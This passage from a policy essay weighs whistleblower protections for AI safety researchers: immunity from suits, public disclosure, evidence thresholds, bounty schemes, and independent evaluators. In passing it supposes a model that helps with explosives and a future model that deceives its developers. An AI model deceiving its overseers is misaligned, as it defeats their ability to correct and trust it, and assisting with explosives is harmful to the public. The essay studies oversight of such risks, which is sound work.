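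The researcher also needs protection from being sued or prosecuted. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets might not cover the explosives results, because hiding them may not be illegal. Ganz and Koch would give whistleblowers immunity from civil and criminal liability for any protected disclosure. Without that immunity, the company might still be able to sue her even if a statute barred it from firing her.

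Going to a newspaper creates the greatest risk of a leak. Ganz and Koch still say an excellent bill would protect public disclosure, at least for imminent and material dangers to health and safety. The researcher has ten days before the release, so an office that promised feedback within three months would be of little use to her. To keep such warnings out of the press, a legislature would have to give the office a much faster procedure for urgent cases.

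### Alarms about dangers that may never arrive

Business groups worry that researchers will claim protection whenever they disagree with a decision to release a model. This researcher's warning is fairly easy to check, because another expert can run the same tests. If a colleague warned, without test results, that the next model will probably deceive its developers, he might be right, but an official could do little with the warning.

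The usual wording, "substantial and specific danger", would probably protect her but not him. This wording would sometimes exclude a correct warning. It would also encourage people to gather evidence before they report, and an expert office could help them by explaining what evidence it would need.

The website Extinction Bounties proposes paying people who report dangerous AI work, but only if the accusation leads to a conviction. This condition would discourage baseless accusations, but it would not limit false claims for protection from retaliation, and nobody could earn a reward for exposing dangerous work that was legal.

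The same website concedes that large fines for poorly defined violations could frighten researchers away from useful work, including safety research. Rewarding people who reveal hidden tests could also lead a company to avoid tests that might produce embarrassing results. The researcher's employer, for example, would have had no result to hide if it had never tested the model for help with explosives.

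Without a rule requiring certain tests, bounties for revealing hidden results could reward a company's employees for exposing the tests it ran while leaving a less careful competitor alone. That is a good reason to require the tests before offering the money. California's proposal for independent testing would make it harder for a company to stay ignorant of what such tests would show.

### Mistrust inside safety teams

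Safety teams need to discuss bad results openly. If reporting a test result could earn one member $10 million, the others might hesitate to share their doubts, and managers might show the results to fewer people.

The mistrust can arise even when no bounty is on offer, as it did when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 in a dispute over sensitive information. Trust within a company also does not ensure that the public learns of a danger. According to Koch and two co-authors, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced it. They say it also kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it.

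A reward programme could still limit the harm by normally requiring insiders to raise the problem inside the company first, as the car safety law does, with exceptions for urgent dangers and for problems that managers already know about. The researcher would qualify because her manager had read the results. A colleague who went straight to the office with a result that nobody else had seen would not qualify. The office could also keep awards secret so that colleagues would not know who had received one.

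Outside testers would give the public another source of information if a company started hiding results from its own staff. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends legal safe harbours for independent evaluators as well as protection for whistleblowers. An evaluator with the right to run its own tests before the release might discover the explosives problem even if the researcher said nothing.
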